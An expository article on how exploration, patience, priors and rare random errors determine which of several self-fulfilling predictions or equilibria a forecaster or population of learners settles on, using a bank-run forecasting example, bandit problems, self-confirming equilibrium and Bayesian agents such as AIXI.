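# How exploration selects among self-fulfilling predictions

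## Predictions that help bring about what they predict

A self-fulfilling prediction comes true at least partly because someone makes it and people act on it. In a bank run, the usual example, depositors who expect a bank to fail withdraw their money, and enough withdrawals can sink a bank that would otherwise have survived. The term goes back to *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* by the sociologist Merton (1948), which describes a fictional bank that was solvent until a false rumour of insolvency caused a run on it in 1932. Merton contrasted this with astronomy, where predicting the return of Halley's comet does not affect its orbit. He also named the opposite case, the "suicidal prophecy", which fails because it changes people's behaviour.

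Some situations allow several self-fulfilling predictions. For example, a prediction of a bank run may come true if depositors believe it, and so may a prediction of no run. A forecaster that cares only about being right has no reason to prefer one to the other. Which one prevails depends on where the forecaster starts and how it learns and explores from there. Exploring means trying, deliberately or at random, a prediction, belief or action other than the one that now looks best.

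### A newspaper and a bank

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper whose AI system publishes a probability p that a certain bank will suffer a run. Readers look at the number when they decide whether to withdraw their money, so the true probability of a run depends on p. In the example it equals

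f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The prediction map f takes the announced probability and returns the probability that holds once the announcement is out. If the newspaper prints 0, the true probability is 0.081, because a few depositors are nervous anyway. If it prints 0.5, the true probability is 0.476, and if it prints 0.8, the true probability is 0.821. Almost every number the newspaper could print is slightly wrong. The exceptions are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, where one of the three brackets is zero and so f(p) = p. These fixed points of the map are self-fulfilling predictions in the exact sense that each is accurate if the newspaper prints it.

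*Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (Diamond and Dybvig, 1983) gave an economic explanation for why depositors behave like this. In its model, a bank puts deposits into long-term projects. A unit of money grows to R if the bank leaves it in for two periods, but the bank gets back only the original unit if it pulls out after one. The bank still promises more than one unit to anyone who withdraws early, pays people in the order they queue, and divides what remains among those who wait. Some depositors need their money early, while the others can wait and have to guess what everyone else will do.

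Suppose R is 2 and the bank promises 1.2 for early withdrawal. If only a quarter of depositors withdraw, each of those who wait gets about 1.87, so waiting is better. If everyone tries to withdraw, the bank runs out of money after paying five sixths of them, and anyone who waited gets nothing. A patient depositor who expects more than two thirds of depositors to withdraw does better to withdraw too. Both a run and an orderly day therefore come about if people expect them. Diamond and Dybvig add that the trigger for a run need not have anything to do with the bank's health. It could be a negative government forecast or "even sunspots", provided everyone sees it and takes it as a sign of what others will do.

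### Why two of the fixed points attract and one repels

A newspaper does not normally know f, but it can correct its predictions. Suppose it prints the same number in many similar towns, counts the share of banks that suffer runs, and prints that share next time. Starting from p₀, it prints f(p₀), then f(f(p₀)), and so on. Mathematicians call this fixed-point iteration. Oesterheld and colleagues show that a forecaster follows the same process when it keeps choosing the best report for the situation its previous report created.

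Near a fixed point, the outcome of this process depends on the slope of f. If the newspaper's forecast is off by a small amount e, its next forecast is off by roughly e times the slope. The slope of the bank-run map is −0.035 + 4.8p − 4.5p², which is 0.4 at the low fixed point (0.1), 1.225 at the middle one (0.6) and 0.64 at the high one (0.9). Each correction therefore removes about 60% of the error near 0.1 and about 36% near 0.9, but makes the error about 22% larger near 0.6. The outer two fixed points are attracting, meaning that nearby predictions return to them, and the middle one is repelling. A newspaper that printed exactly 0.6 would be accurate and could keep printing it, but even a tiny miscount would move its later forecasts away from 0.6.

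Two starting points on either side of 0.6 show how far that journey goes.

| Corrections made | Starting from 0.55 | Starting from 0.65 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.550 | 0.650 |
| 1 | 0.538 | 0.660 |
| 2 | 0.523 | 0.672 |
| 5 | 0.454 | 0.721 |
| 10 | 0.223 | 0.827 |
| 15 | 0.104 | 0.887 |
| 20 | 0.100 | 0.899 |

The two newspapers start ten percentage points apart and have the same method and readers, but one ends in a town where runs are rare and the other in a town where they are nearly certain. The basin of a fixed point is the set of starting points from which a process ends there. Under repeated correction, the basin of 0.1 is everything below 0.6, and the basin of 0.9 is everything above 0.6.

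Nobody in this story is trying to bring about a run, or even to make a self-fulfilling forecast. A forum post, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness*, makes the same point about an imagined prediction machine. Its operators keep asking one question, and each time the machine takes account of how people will respond to its previous answer. The answer keeps changing until the machine happens to reach a fixed point, which is an answer that stays the same once people's response to it is taken into account.

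Whether predictions settle at a fixed point also depends on how the forecaster corrects them. If people act against a forecast so that f(p) = 1 − p, the only fixed point is 0.5. A newspaper that starts at 0.3 and adopts each new frequency as its next forecast alternates between 0.3 and 0.7 forever. If it moves only halfway towards the new frequency, it reaches 0.5 in one step. In general, full correction converges to a fixed point from close enough starting predictions when the slope of f there has an absolute value below 1.

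### When a correct forecast exists, and when there is only one

Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem to show that a public forecast can be correct even though people react to it. Some social scientists in the 1950s had thought that this reaction might make correct public prediction impossible. Herbert Simon applied the same theorem to election polls in the same year. For a single probability, the gap f(p) − p cannot be negative at p = 0 or positive at p = 1, because f(p) must lie between 0 and 1. If f is continuous, meaning that it has no jumps, the gap must be zero at some p, which is a fixed point.

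The theorem is sound, so critics have questioned its assumptions. *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity* (Harel, 2026) gives several reasons why continuity might fail. A candidate's vote share in a town with ten voters can take only eleven values, newspapers round their polls, and shoppers treat $39.99 and $40 as quite different prices. The limited number of values matters little for the bank-run forecast, since a probability can take any value from 0 to 1 even though the run either happens or does not. Thresholds are a more serious problem. Suppose the authorities announce a rescue whenever the published probability reaches 0.5, so that the true probability of a run is 0.8 below that threshold and 0.2 at or above it. No published probability would then be correct. Harel concludes that where continuity fails, a correct forecast may or may not exist, and each case has to be examined.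 *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) gives a more negative result for markets under uncertainty, where a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless it is based on a very narrow class of data.

A correct prediction may also exist without forecasters being able to find it. Looking back on the debate over self-defeating forecasts, Grunberg (1986) held in *Predictability and Reflexivity* that in most cases at least one correct public prediction exists "conceptually". Palacio-Vera (2023) points out in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* that to calculate it, the forecaster would have to know the whole reaction function, including how far people will believe the forecast. Few forecasters know anything close to this, so trial and correction matter a great deal in practice.

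The number of fixed points also depends on the slope of f. If the slope is below 1 everywhere, f(p) − p decreases as p rises, so it can equal zero only once. (With more than two possible outcomes, the corresponding result is Banach's theorem, which requires f to bring any two predictions closer together by at least some fixed proportion.) If there is only one correct forecast, exploration may help the newspaper find it sooner, but there are no others to select among. The bank-run map has more than one fixed point because its slope exceeds 1 between 0.3 and about 0.77. In that range, raising the forecast by one percentage point raises the actual probability of a run by more than one percentage point.

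Palacio-Vera's distinction between "trackers" and "hermits" helps to tell in advance whether f can have several fixed points. Trackers do what they expect others to do, as depositors do in a bank run. Hermits do the opposite, like drivers who avoid the road they expect to be crowded. In a population of hermits, f falls as p rises, so it has at most one fixed point. Several fixed points require trackers who respond strongly enough. Institutions can also change f. In Diamond and Dybvig's model, government deposit insurance makes waiting the better choice for every patient depositor, whatever the others do, so a run is no longer an equilibrium, regardless of what anyone forecasts.

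### Why accuracy does not choose

When several fixed points remain, calibration, the usual test of probability forecasts, does not determine which one a forecaster should choose. A forecaster is calibrated if events given a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time, and likewise for every other figure. Suppose a hundred towns all follow the bank-run map. If the newspaper prints 0.1 in each, about ten banks suffer runs; if it prints 0.9, about ninety do. The newspaper is perfectly calibrated in both cases, but the second forecast leads to about eighty more runs.

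More data will not help, since every additional town confirms whichever figure the newspaper is printing. A scoring rule, which rewards the forecaster based on its forecasts and what then happened, can rank some fixed points above others. "Forecasters scored on events their forecasts affect" works out which bank-run forecast such a rule rewards. Preferring 0.1 because bank runs are harmful is a judgement about outcomes, which a forecaster that aims only at accuracy does not make.

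### The same structure with many predictors

The same problem arises without the newspaper. Each depositor privately predicts what the others will do and acts on that prediction, and together their actions determine whether the predictions were right. Game theorists call the stable outcomes Nash equilibria, which are sets of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by deviating alone. If everybody else waits, a patient depositor who withdraws gets 1.2 instead of 1.87. If everybody else runs, a depositor who waits gets nothing instead of a fair chance of 1.2. Both outcomes are therefore equilibria, and in both, each depositor has correctly predicted what the others would do.

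Oesterheld and colleagues construct a two-player "oracle game" that applies to the newspaper's case. One player chooses a forecast p to match the other's number q, while the other chooses q to match f(p). The Nash equilibria of this game are exactly the fixed points of f. Results about how players settle on one equilibrium therefore bear on how a forecaster settles on one self-fulfilling forecast, provided the learning rule is the same or close to it.

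### Ways of exploring

A newspaper that only ever corrects itself will stay in the basin where it began. To learn what would happen elsewhere, it has to print something other than its current best forecast. The simplest scheme is random announcement. In each round, with a small probability ε called the exploration rate, the newspaper prints a random number between 0 and 1 instead of its forecast. A random announcement may also land on the far side of 0.6, and ordinary correction then carries the newspaper to the other attracting fixed point. The section "How rare random errors favour one equilibrium over another" covers how often this happens in the long run.

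Under the ε-greedy rule, a depositor explores by picking an action at random with probability ε, and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimated value. With ε at 0.1 and two actions, a depositor who thinks it best to wait will still withdraw 5% of the time. This rule doesn't account for how much value a mistake would lose. Softmax exploration accounts for this by choosing each action with probability proportional to exp(value/T), where T is the temperature. If waiting has an estimated value of 1.87 and withdrawing 1.2, the depositor waits 99.9% of the time at a temperature of 0.1, about 66% at 1, and only 52% at 10.

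A player can also explore by resampling beliefs. The depositor drops the current estimate of the danger, draws a new one at random, and acts on it for a while as if it were true. This trial lasts longer than an ε-greedy action. A depositor learns little from a single stray withdrawal about a world in which people expect a run, but acting on that expectation for a while might help to create one.

Sociologists and psychologists use a controlled version of this to test whether a belief is self-fulfilling. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (Biggs, 2011) describes the best-known case, a 1968 study in which Rosenthal and Jacobson picked pupils at random, persuaded their teachers that these pupils had unusually high potential, and compared them with their classmates at the end of the school year. Because the pupils were chosen at random, any difference between the groups had to come from the teachers'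 expectations. Biggs also notes that after newspapers reported the findings, teachers in later studies may well have grown suspicious when psychologists gave them lists of gifted children. Random forecasts have the same problem. If readers learn that one forecast in ten is arbitrary, they will probably trust all ten a little less, and the newspaper's exploration will have changed the relationship between forecasts and outcomes that it was meant to measure.

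### Beliefs nobody has tested, and predictions that are true when made

Exploration has two different effects that are easy to confuse. The first is to correct false beliefs. Suppose a depositor never opens an account at a rival bank because she falsely believes it charges a fee for every withdrawal. Nothing she sees contradicts this belief, but one visit would permanently refute it.

The forecast of 0.9, by contrast, was accurate every time the newspaper printed it. If the newspaper prints 0.1 as an experiment and runs fall to one bank in ten, that does not show that 0.9 was a mistake, because 0.9 would be accurate again if the newspaper went back to printing it. The experiment has moved the town to another state, in which 0.1 is accurate. Merton's definition can obscure this, because he describes the self-fulfilling prophecy as false at the outset. That is true of the rumour in his parable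 that the bank was already insolvent, but a forecast that the bank would fail became true as soon as enough people believed it. Biggs prefers to call such beliefs "false or arbitrary". The forecast of 0.9 is arbitrary because the rate of bank runs would have been different if people had believed a different forecast.

Both kinds of belief can exist in one newsroom. An editor who has printed 0.9 for years may suppose that the town's banks are weak and that nine in ten would suffer runs whatever the paper printed. Biggs regards this misunderstanding, in which people think their belief reflects a reality that it actually creates, as part of what makes a prophecy self-fulfilling. By printing 0.1 for a few weeks, the editor would learn that the paper's forecasts had been helping to cause the runs, but would find no errors in the forecasts themselves.

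## False beliefs that survive because no one tests them

The depositor who wrongly thinks that a rival bank charges for every withdrawal resembles a gambler who has given up on a good slot machine. Statisticians call the gambler's problem a two-armed bandit. A learner repeatedly chooses between two arms whose average payoffs are unknown, and sees only what the chosen arm pays. *How to incentivize self-interested agents to explore when they prefer to exploit?* (2024) describes a simple version in which each arm pays a fixed amount, and people choose one after another and tell their successors what they got. Suppose everyone expects 0.6 from the first arm and 0.5 from the second. The first person pulls the first arm and gets 0.55. That is less than expected but still more than 0.5, so everyone afterwards pulls the first arm too, and nobody discovers that the second pays 0.9.

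If people had overestimated the second arm, they would have pulled it and corrected their mistake. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) studies this asymmetry, known as the hot stove effect, in which learners correct their overestimates but not their underestimates. The bias remains even if learners choose the worse-looking option less often rather than avoid it entirely. Denrell shows that most Bayesian learners, who update their beliefs by the rules of probability, also end up underestimating an option's value.

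### Why an optimal learner may give up on the better arm

A far-sighted learner will sometimes try the option that looks worse in order to learn about it. Rothschild (1974), in *A Two-Armed Bandit Theory of Market Pricing*, showed that this does not guarantee finding the better option. In his example, a shop chooses between two prices without knowing how customers will respond to either. Even if the shop balances learning against earning optimally, it may end up charging the worse price forever.

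A small example shows why. One arm always pays 0.5. The other pays 1 or 0. It is equally likely to be a good arm, which pays 1 in 80% of pulls, or a bad arm, which pays 1 in 20%. Each success multiplies the odds that the arm is good by four, and each failure divides them by four. The optimal policy is to keep pulling the uncertain arm until failures outnumber successes by a certain margin, then switch to the safe arm. The margin depends on the discount factor, which is the value of a payoff in the next round relative to the same payoff now.

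| Discount factor | Margin of failures at which the learner stops | Chance of abandoning a good arm forever |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 25% |
| 0.9 | 2 | 6.25% |
| 0.99 | 3 | 1.6% |

More patient learners make the mistake less often, but some still make it. A learner with a discount factor of 0.9 who stops after two straight failures thinks there is a 6% chance that the arm is good. That estimate is correct given the evidence. It never changes after that, because pulling the safe arm gives no evidence about the other one.

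### How often a learner has to keep testing

A learner can avoid this trap by continuing to test at random. Suppose it tests the neglected arm in round t with probability 1/t, independently of earlier rounds. The chance that it makes no test between round 100 and round 10,000 is 1%, and this chance falls toward zero as the period is extended. The same holds from any later round, so the tests never end. If the probability is 1/t² instead, the learner has a 99% chance of never testing the arm again after round 100.

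If a learner tests a belief with probability 1/t in round t, the expected number of tests is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without limit. If the probability is 1/t², the expected number is 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, or about 1.64. By the Borel–Cantelli lemmas, with probability 1, independent tests recur forever if their probabilities have an infinite sum and eventually stop if the sum is finite. Only the infinite case requires independence. For example, a learner could draw one random number u between 0 and 1 at the start and test in every round where u is less than 1/t. The probability of a test in round t would still be 1/t, but there would be no tests after round 1/u.

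A learner who tests with probability 1/t in round t eventually learns the neglected arm's true average, and the share of rounds it spends on tests shrinks to zero. But it learns very slowly, because only about 14 tests are expected in the first million rounds. A learner with a constant exploration rate learns faster but keeps using rounds for tests long after they stop being useful.

### Self-confirming equilibrium

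In a game, the untested belief may be about what another player would do. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1993) defines a state in which each player's strategy is a best response to that player's beliefs, and those beliefs are correct about everything that happens when the players follow their strategies. Beliefs about situations that never arise may be false. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (Formenti, 2026) notes that Pierpaolo Battigalli independently introduced the idea in 1987 as conjectural equilibrium.

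*Learning and Type Compatibility in Signaling Games* (Fudenberg and He, 2017) uses a game that can be read as a job application. Applicants are strong or weak with equal probability, and employers cannot tell which. If an applicant doesn't apply, both the applicant and the employer get 0. If the applicant applies, the payoffs are as follows, with the applicant's first.

| | Employer hires | Employer rejects |
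|---|---|---|
| Strong applicant applies | 2, 2 | −2, 0 |
| Weak applicant applies | 1, −1 | −3, 0 |

An employer does better to hire if the chance that an applicant is strong exceeds one third. Suppose employers think that half of any applicants would be strong, so they would hire anyone who applied. But potential applicants of both types believe that employers reject nearly everyone, so none of them apply. A single application would reveal the mistake, but without one, nobody sees anything that contradicts their beliefs, which makes this a self-confirming equilibrium. It is not a Nash equilibrium, because a strong applicant would gain 2 by applying and a weak one would gain 1.

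In one of the game's Nash equilibria, nobody applies either, but for a different reason. Employers would reject any applicant because they believe that anyone who applies is probably weak. A test application would only confirm what applicants already believe. Here the employers hold the untested belief, and they cannot test it until someone applies.

Levine and Fudenberg also stated conditions under which a self-confirming equilibrium must have the same outcome as some Nash equilibrium, but Kamada (2010) disproved that theorem with a counterexample in *Strongly Consistent Self‐Confirming Equilibrium*. Better information can partly replace experiments. Formenti proves, for a more general version of self-confirming equilibrium, that more informative feedback about other players leaves fewer self-confirming outcomes. If applicants could see how employers would treat an application without sending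 one, their false belief would not last.

### How patient applicants change employers' minds

Fudenberg and He also let the players learn over many rounds. In their numerical example, applicants start out thinking that an employer is slightly more likely to reject than to hire. A strong applicant who cares only about the current round therefore expects to lose about 0.1 by applying, so never applies. The employer starts out thinking that only one applicant in four would be strong.

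At a discount factor of 0.92, a strong applicant applies anyway to see what happens, and the employer rejects the application. In this simplified model, the employer later learns that a strong applicant applied and a weak one stayed away. It raises its estimate that an applicant is strong from 25% to 40%, which is enough for it to hire next time. The strong applicant does not know this and now puts the chance of success at only 32%, but is just patient enough to try again. The employer hires, and from then on the strong applicant always applies.

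The general argument does not depend on these numbers. Applying is always worth 1 more to a strong applicant than to a weak one, so a strong applicant never gives up before a weak one with the same experience. A strong applicant who is patient enough will also keep applying for as long as necessary. Employers therefore see at least as many applications from strong applicants as from weak ones, and eventually start hiring.

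Fudenberg and He extend this to signalling games, in which a sender with private information chooses a signal and a receiver responds. One type of sender is more compatible with a signal than another if the signal is strictly the first type's best choice whenever it is at least as good as any alternative for the second. In large populations of patient, long-lived players, learning can lead only to Nash equilibria in which receivers' beliefs about unused signals follow this ordering. Patience therefore rules out some self-consistent equilibria.

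Even very patient players leave some beliefs untested. *Superstition and rational learning* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2006) discusses a rule in the Code of Hammurabi that settled accusations by whether the accused survived in a river. A belief that lightning strikes criminals would not last, because young people who experimented with crime would discover it was false. The belief that the river drowns the guilty matters only after someone has committed a crime and someone else has made an accusation. Where crime is rare, people who might accuse falsely get too few chances to do so for testing the belief to be worthwhile. False beliefs about events two or more steps away from normal behaviour are therefore more likely to survive.

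### Learners who dislike unknown odds

Ambiguity aversion, like impatience, discourages experiments. Economists use the term for many people's preference for a bet with known odds over one with unknown odds. Battigalli, Francetich and colleagues (2019), in *Learning and self-confirming long-run biases*, study how this preference affects learning. Their decision maker works out the expected payoff of an action under each possible model of the world, applies a concave function to these payoffs, averages the results, and converts the average back into a payoff. This function rises ever more slowly, so a model with a below-average payoff lowers the result by more than a model with a payoff equally far above average raises it.

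Two urns each pay 1 when a green ball is drawn. Half the balls in the first urn are green. The second urn is equally likely to have 20% or 90% green balls, so a bet on it wins 55% of the time on average, and an ambiguity-neutral learner chooses it. An ambiguity-averse learner whose concave function is the square root values the second urn at only about 0.487, less than the first urn's 0.5. If this learner looks only one round ahead, they choose the first urn, learn nothing about the second, and make the same choice next time.

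A more patient learner may still try the second urn for the information. But the learner can only learn something new from actions with unknown odds, so a dislike of unknown odds discourages exploration. Battigalli and colleagues prove that under their conditions actions and beliefs converge to a self-confirming equilibrium with probability 1, and argue that ambiguity aversion makes the learner more likely to get stuck in what they call a "certainty trap". Earlier work found that greater ambiguity aversion also enlarges the set of self-confirming equilibria. Formenti shows that this does not hold in general when players also worry that all their models may be wrong.

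### A prior that deters every experiment

A strong enough expectation of harm can stop an agent from experimenting at all. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved this for AIXI, a theoretical agent that gives every computable environment a prior probability and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. AIXI can't be built because it would need unlimited computation, but it shows what Bayesian reasoning can achieve without practical limits.

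Leike and Hutter pick any computable policy and add one environment to the agent's prior. In this environment everything is normal while the agent follows the policy, but after any deviation the reward, which can range from 0 to 1, is 0 forever. They call this outcome "hell". The added environment gets a relative weight of 1, and the agent's original prior gets a relative weight of c, a small constant. If c is 0.01, the agent thinks there is about a 99% chance that deviating leads to hell.

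While the agent follows the policy, both parts of the prior predict the same observations, so its 99% belief in hell never changes. A deviation earns nothing if hell is real and at most 1 otherwise, so its expected value is below 0.01. The agent will therefore follow the policy as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing so, however poor the policy is. Making the agent more patient would not help, because the punishment it fears lasts forever. Leike and Hutter call such a prior dogmatic.

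### Thompson sampling and the grain of truth

The most studied remedy is Thompson sampling, a form of the belief resampling described earlier. The agent draws an environment at random, weighted by its current beliefs, and follows the best policy for it. With the dogmatic prior above, about one draw in a hundred comes from the original prior rather than from hell. For some of these draws the best policy is to deviate, and a single deviation shows whether hell exists. The 1% does not shrink while the agent obeys, so the agent eventually tests its belief. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, proves that Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal, meaning that the value of the agent's policy approaches the best achievable from its current situation.

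Applying this result to several agents requires each agent's prior to give some probability to what the others actually do. Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, called this a grain of truth and showed that Bayesian players who have it and know the game they are playing come close to a Nash equilibrium. It is hard to find a large class of strategies that also contains the best responses to beliefs about that class. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, give an example from the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Their class contains strategies that cooperate until some fixed round, or until the other player defects, and then defect forever. The best response to any belief about these strategies is also in the class. This is no longer true if the class also includes tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's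 last move.

Leike and colleagues construct a class that contains every computable strategy and the relevant best responses. They use a reflective oracle, a theoretical device that answers questions about the probable output of programs, including programs that consult the oracle. The oracle avoids paradoxes by answering at random in some borderline cases.

A grain of truth is not enough if the agents do not know the game. In matching pennies, one player wins when two coins show the same side and the other wins when they differ. Leike and colleagues describe two Bayesian agents with dogmatic priors playing this game. The first, who wins on a match, repeats heads, heads, tails, and the second always plays heads, so the first wins two thirds of the rounds. Either could win every round by playing the best response to the other, but neither deviates because each expects that deviating would go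 badly.

If all the agents use Thompson sampling instead, they converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium in any computable game, even if they don't initially know the rules or that other players exist. For any margin, however small, the probability that an agent could gain more than that margin by switching strategy goes to zero. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) gives fuller proofs and also covers Bayesian players who know the game.

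The theorem does not determine which equilibrium the agents reach. In the bank run, a population that always runs and one that always waits are both consistent with the theorem. The outcome may depend on the agents' priors and their first few random draws. The proof also assumes that all agents share one reflective oracle, which Wyeth and colleagues describe as selecting a fixed point for the players' beliefs about one another, so some of the selection happens before the agents start to learn. Wyeth and colleagues admit that a shared oracle is hard to justify, but suggest that members of a common culture might have something like it.

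### Mistakes that cannot be undone

So far, a failed experiment has set the learner back a round or two. If a mistake is permanent, the agent with the dogmatic prior may be right to obey, because hell may be real and the agent cannot safely find out. An agent that draws another belief and deviates will learn the truth, but if the fear was justified, it will also get zero reward forever.

This agent would still count as asymptotically optimal, because the definition compares it with the best any policy could do from its current situation. In hell, every policy earns zero, so anything the agent does is optimal. Leike therefore proves a stronger guarantee, that total losses grow more slowly than the number of rounds, only for environments where agents can recover from their mistakes.

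*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) takes the objection further. An agent that is guaranteed to become optimal in every computable environment has to try everything infinitely often. It will therefore eventually cause any given event, including its own destruction, unless it first loses the ability to do so, which the paper calls being incapacitated. The main theorem assumes that the agent never reaches a state where near-maximal rewards are certain forever, because it could then stop exploring. For the asymptotically optimal agents known at the time, the result holds even without this assumption.

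An agent that is guaranteed to test every false belief eventually is thus also guaranteed to take every risk open to it. A newspaper has a milder version of this problem. If it experiments by printing a 90% chance of a bank run, it may learn how readers respond, but a bank that fails as a result will not reopen when the forecast returns to 10%.

### When more data does not remove a false belief

Testing can also fail because the learner has never considered the truth. Suppose a safe arm pays 0.55 and a risky arm pays 1 half the time and 0 otherwise. The learner is sure that the risky arm pays off either 30% or 60% of the time. The data fit 60% better, so the learner keeps testing the risky arm and grows more confident in 60%, even though the safe arm pays more on average. Economists call the learner's model misspecified because it doesn't include the truth. The statistician Robert Berk proved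 in 1966 that beliefs concentrate on whichever possibilities fit the data best, whether or not they are true.

*Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (Jin, 2026) examines which explanation a Bayesian learner comes to believe when several fit equally well. In one example, a worker with a stalled career considers two explanations. Either she has no ability, in which case her circumstances make no difference, or she has some ability and her circumstances exactly cancel it out. Both predict the same results. The first requires only that her ability be zero, while the second requires both ability and circumstances to take particular values. More combinations of ability and circumstances therefore come close to fitting the first explanation, and its odds against the second grow roughly with the square root of the number of observations. If the second explanation is true, more data of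 the same kind makes the worker more certain of the wrong one. She would need a different kind of evidence, perhaps from working in another team.

A false belief can persist even when the learner has considered the truth and can experiment. Suppose a shop with no costs would sell 10 − x units on average at price x, so that its best price is 5. The owner believes that average sales are about 13.33 − 2x, and therefore sets a price of about 3.33. The owner expects to sell about 6.67 units on average at that price, and does, so average sales don't reveal the error. The shop earns about 22.2 per period instead of 25. This is a Berk–Nash equilibrium, in which an action is best given beliefs that fit the data from that action as well as possible.

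An owner who tried other prices might discover the mistake. *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part II* (2026) shows that the mistake can persist even if the owner experiments optimally. For any fixed discount factor and any probability below 1, initial beliefs concentrated closely enough around certain false equilibrium beliefs stay nearby with at least that probability. *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part I* (2026) has a similar result for a broad class of smooth decision rules.

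This does not contradict Fudenberg and He's result that people with given beliefs will test them if they are patient enough, because the newer theorem holds patience fixed and shows that strong enough beliefs can survive it. In the bandit whose good arm succeeds 80% of the time, a learner with a discount factor of 0.99 tolerates several failures if it starts out thinking the arm is equally likely to be good or bad, but never pulls the arm if it starts out giving it less than about a 2% chance of being good.

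## How rare random errors favour one equilibrium over another

Testing can permanently remove a false belief, but not a forecast that comes true whenever the newspaper prints it. Random errors can still move a population from one self-fulfilling prediction into the basin of attraction of another. If some predictions are harder to leave than others, the population will spend most of its time at those in the long run.

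### How luck overturns a settled opinion

*Self-Fulfilling Prophecies, Quasi-Non-Ergodicity & Wealth Inequality* (Bouchaud and Farmer, 2020) models an economy in which the probability of a public event depends on how likely people think it is. The event might be an optimistic article by an influential journalist, who is more likely to write one when the public is optimistic. Each period, everyone sees whether the event happened and moves their belief a fraction λ of the way towards 1 if it did, or towards 0 if it did not. With λ at 0.1, a belief of 0.5 becomes 0.55 or 0.45. After 1/λ periods, an observation has about a third of its original weight.

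In the simplest version, the true probability equals the average belief, so every probability is a fixed point. If people live forever and weight all their observations equally, early luck determines which probability they converge on. In simulations with 500,000 people, almost all disagreement disappeared within 75 rounds, but each run settled on a different probability.

An appendix replaces this with an S-shaped prediction map,

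F(p) = ½(1 + tanh(ζ(p − ½))),

where ζ controls the steepness. With ζ at 3, the map has attracting fixed points at about 0.07 and 0.93 and a repelling one at 0.5. As with the bank-run map, several fixed points require a slope above 1 somewhere in the middle. The slope actually has to be a little higher than that, because a small fraction of people die each period and newcomers arrive with random beliefs, which pulls average opinion back towards 0.5.

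If outcomes were not random, opinion would settle at one of the outer fixed points and stay there. Because they are random, a long enough run of unlikely outcomes can carry the average belief past the middle, after which ordinary learning takes it to the other side. Bouchaud and Farmer show that when λ is small, the typical time between such flips grows like (1/λ)·exp(A/λ), where A is a constant that depends on the shape of the map. Bouchaud (2026), in *Non-Equilibrium Economics*, gives the same result as a flip rate of about λ·exp(−A/λ). When λ is smaller, each outcome moves beliefs less, so crossing the middle takes a longer run of unlikely outcomes, and the probability of such a run falls exponentially with its length.

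The same approximation shows which bank-run forecast luck favours. Suppose readers learn in this way about bank runs, and the newspaper publishes their average belief. If there are no newcomers, the constant A for leaving a fixed point is the area under the curve

2·|p − f(p)| / (p(1 − p))

between that fixed point and the repelling one at 0.6. The numerator reflects how strongly learning pulls opinion back, and the denominator reflects how random a single yes-or-no outcome is. The area is about 0.17 for the forecast of 0.1 and about 0.05 for the forecast of 0.9. Opinion therefore leaves 0.9 much more easily. With λ at 0.02, it spends several hundred times as long near 0.1 as near 0.9, and with λ at 0.01, more than a hundred thousand times as long.

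Halving λ from 0.02 to 0.01 also makes the wait for a flip about 25 times longer at 0.9 and more than ten thousand times longer at 0.1. Bouchaud and Farmer call such a process quasi-non-ergodic. Its long-run averages do not depend on where it started, but the time they take to settle may exceed a human lifetime. They add that the waiting time is too sensitive to the details for anyone to know it in practice. With λ at 0.01, a mistake of 0.02 in A changes the estimated wait about sevenfold. Bouchaud presents models of this kind as plausible scenarios rather than calibrated theories, so the formula explains how opinion could flip but does not show that any particular crash happened this way.

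Toda (2026), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies, Quasi Nonergodicity, and Wealth Inequality*, disputes Bouchaud and Farmer's results on wealth inequality. Their model also lets people bet on their beliefs, and they reported a Gini coefficient for wealth of 0.7 (0 means perfect equality and 1 means one person owns everything). Toda found that their program averaged wealth over successive holders of the same position before measuring inequality. Measured at a single date, the coefficient is 0.883. Toda also rejects their argument about the shape of the wealth distribution's upper tail. Neither criticism affects the flips, which depend only on how beliefs change, and Toda accepts that part of the model.

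### Random announcements that jump the whole distance

In the Bouchaud–Farmer model, crossing from one basin to the other takes luck that builds up over many small steps. If a newspaper instead prints a random number with probability ε in each round, its prediction can cross in a single step, which makes selection much weaker.

A random announcement lands above 0.6 with probability 0.4 when the forecast is 0.1, and below 0.6 with probability 0.6 when the forecast is 0.9. For small ε, the newspaper therefore spends about 60% of its time in the basin of 0.1 and 40% in the basin of 0.9. A smaller ε makes moves between the basins rarer in both directions but leaves these shares unchanged. At ε = 0.01, the average wait for a move is 250 rounds at the low forecast and 167 at the high one.

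Game theorists call a state stochastically stable if it keeps a positive long-run probability as the exploration rate goes to zero. Here both forecasts are stochastically stable, because one random announcement is enough to leave either. If one equilibrium took more errors to leave than the other, only that one would be stochastically stable.

### Counting errors in a stag hunt

Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993), in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, used rare random errors to select among equilibria, as did Peyton Young in the same issue of *Econometrica*. Their players mostly move towards the action that does best against recent play, but occasionally do something else. As Bergin and Lipman (1996) explain in *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*, a population that makes no errors stays at any equilibrium it reaches, so its starting point decides the outcome. Errors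 let the population eventually get from any state to any other, so it has a single long-run distribution that does not depend on where it started.

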